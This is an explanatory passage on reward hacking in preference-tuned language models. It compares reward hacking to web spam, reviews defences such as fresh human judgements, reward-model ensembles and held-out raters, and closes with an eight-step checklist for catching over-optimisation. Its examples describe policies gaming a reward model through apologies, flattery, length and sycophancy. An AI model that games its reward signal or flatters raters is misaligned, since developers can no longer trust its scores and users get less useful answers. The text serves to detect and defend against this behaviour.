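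Reward hacking, in which a policy earns high rewards without doing what its developers wanted, resembles web spam but is harder to contain. A spammer usually has to infer a page's score from changes in rank, while a policy receives a score for every response. Search engines can also demote spam and show a legitimate page instead. After reinforcement learning, all the candidate responses come from the same policy, so there may be no legitimate alternative left. However, developers can stop training and return to an earlier policy, while search engines can't make spammers stop.

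The exploit can be very simple. In an example from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The paper proposes updating the reward model during training with information from the policy's internal states, which differ noticeably between normal and over-optimised responses.

### Defences that carry over from search

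Search companies keep collecting judgements because pages, users and spam change. Reward models also go out of date, as Nie and colleagues found at Meta. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 was correct on 72.5% of comparisons in the September batch but only 57.2% in October's. Adding the October data to its training raised accuracy on that batch to 72.1%, with little loss on the earlier one. In a live trial, reinforcement learning on prompts from the latest model's conversations increased the depth of engagement by 10.6% compared with using prompts from older versions. Fresh judgements are thus one of the best-supported defences, though these results concern engagement rather than quality.

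Another defence is to combine several scorers, as search engines combine many signals so that no single trick can manipulate the ranking. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) applies this to reward models. If three reward models each overrate 5% of bad responses independently, all three will overrate only about one in 8,000. But reward models trained on the same raters' judgments will share many errors, and an ensemble can't correct an error that all its members share, such as overrating flattery. Razin and colleagues suggest that ensembles may also help by making the combined scores less likely to be nearly constant.

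The third is to evaluate with people whose judgements were not used in training. This detects a policy that has learned to exploit the reward model or the habits of particular raters. It is less effective at detecting a policy that exploits mistakes most people make, because human approval is then both the training signal and the test, as *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out. Held-out raters should therefore have more time, relevant expertise or a way to check facts.

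Having several raters judge each pair also makes a test more sensitive. When Nie and colleagues compared a trained reward model with an untrained baseline using single raters' labels, both scored 59.0%. On pairs where three raters agreed, the trained model scored 70.9% and the baseline 66.8%, an improvement that the noisier single-rater labels had hidden.

### Checks for a preference-tuned model

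The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most resource-intensive, so an early failure can make the later ones unnecessary. The first three apply only if a reward model chose the training pairs or supplied the rewards.

1. Have new raters compare pairs of the policy's own responses, and measure how often the reward model agrees with them. It fails if its accuracy is no better than chance, or far below its accuracy on the stored preference set.
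2. Look at the spread of scores among several responses to the same prompt. The reward model is unsuitable for reinforcement learning if most groups have nearly equal scores even though raters see clear differences in quality.
3. Use the reward model to choose from 1, 4, 16 and 64 responses, and have raters or an answer key judge its choices. Falling quality as the number grows is a failure, and so is a top-scored response that often loses to one from the middle of the list.
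4. Compare checkpoints throughout training using judgements that played no part in it. Training has gone too far if the reward keeps rising while these judgements get worse. The developer should then go back to the best earlier checkpoint.
5. Count features such as length, headings, emojis, apologies and farewells before and after tuning, and read the responses with the highest rewards. A sharp rise in any feature that doesn't make answers more useful is a failure, even if the win rate has improved.
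6. Test factual accuracy, reasoning, appropriate refusals and sycophancy separately. The model fails if any of these drops by more than the variation between training runs, unless the developer had accepted that loss in advance.
7. Run a blind comparison on new prompts against both the starting model and a well-tuned DPO baseline, with the answers in random order. About 800 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%. The tuned model fails if it doesn't clearly beat the starting model. If it beats that but not the baseline, the new method has added nothing. A lead that disappears at equal length also counts as a failure, unless raters can point to useful content in the longer answers.
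8. Try the model on a small, random share of users, and follow them for longer than a single conversation. Better immediate ratings don't make up for more complaints, more factual errors or users who later regret following its advice. Any of these should stop the release, as should an expert tester's objection that nobody has resolved.
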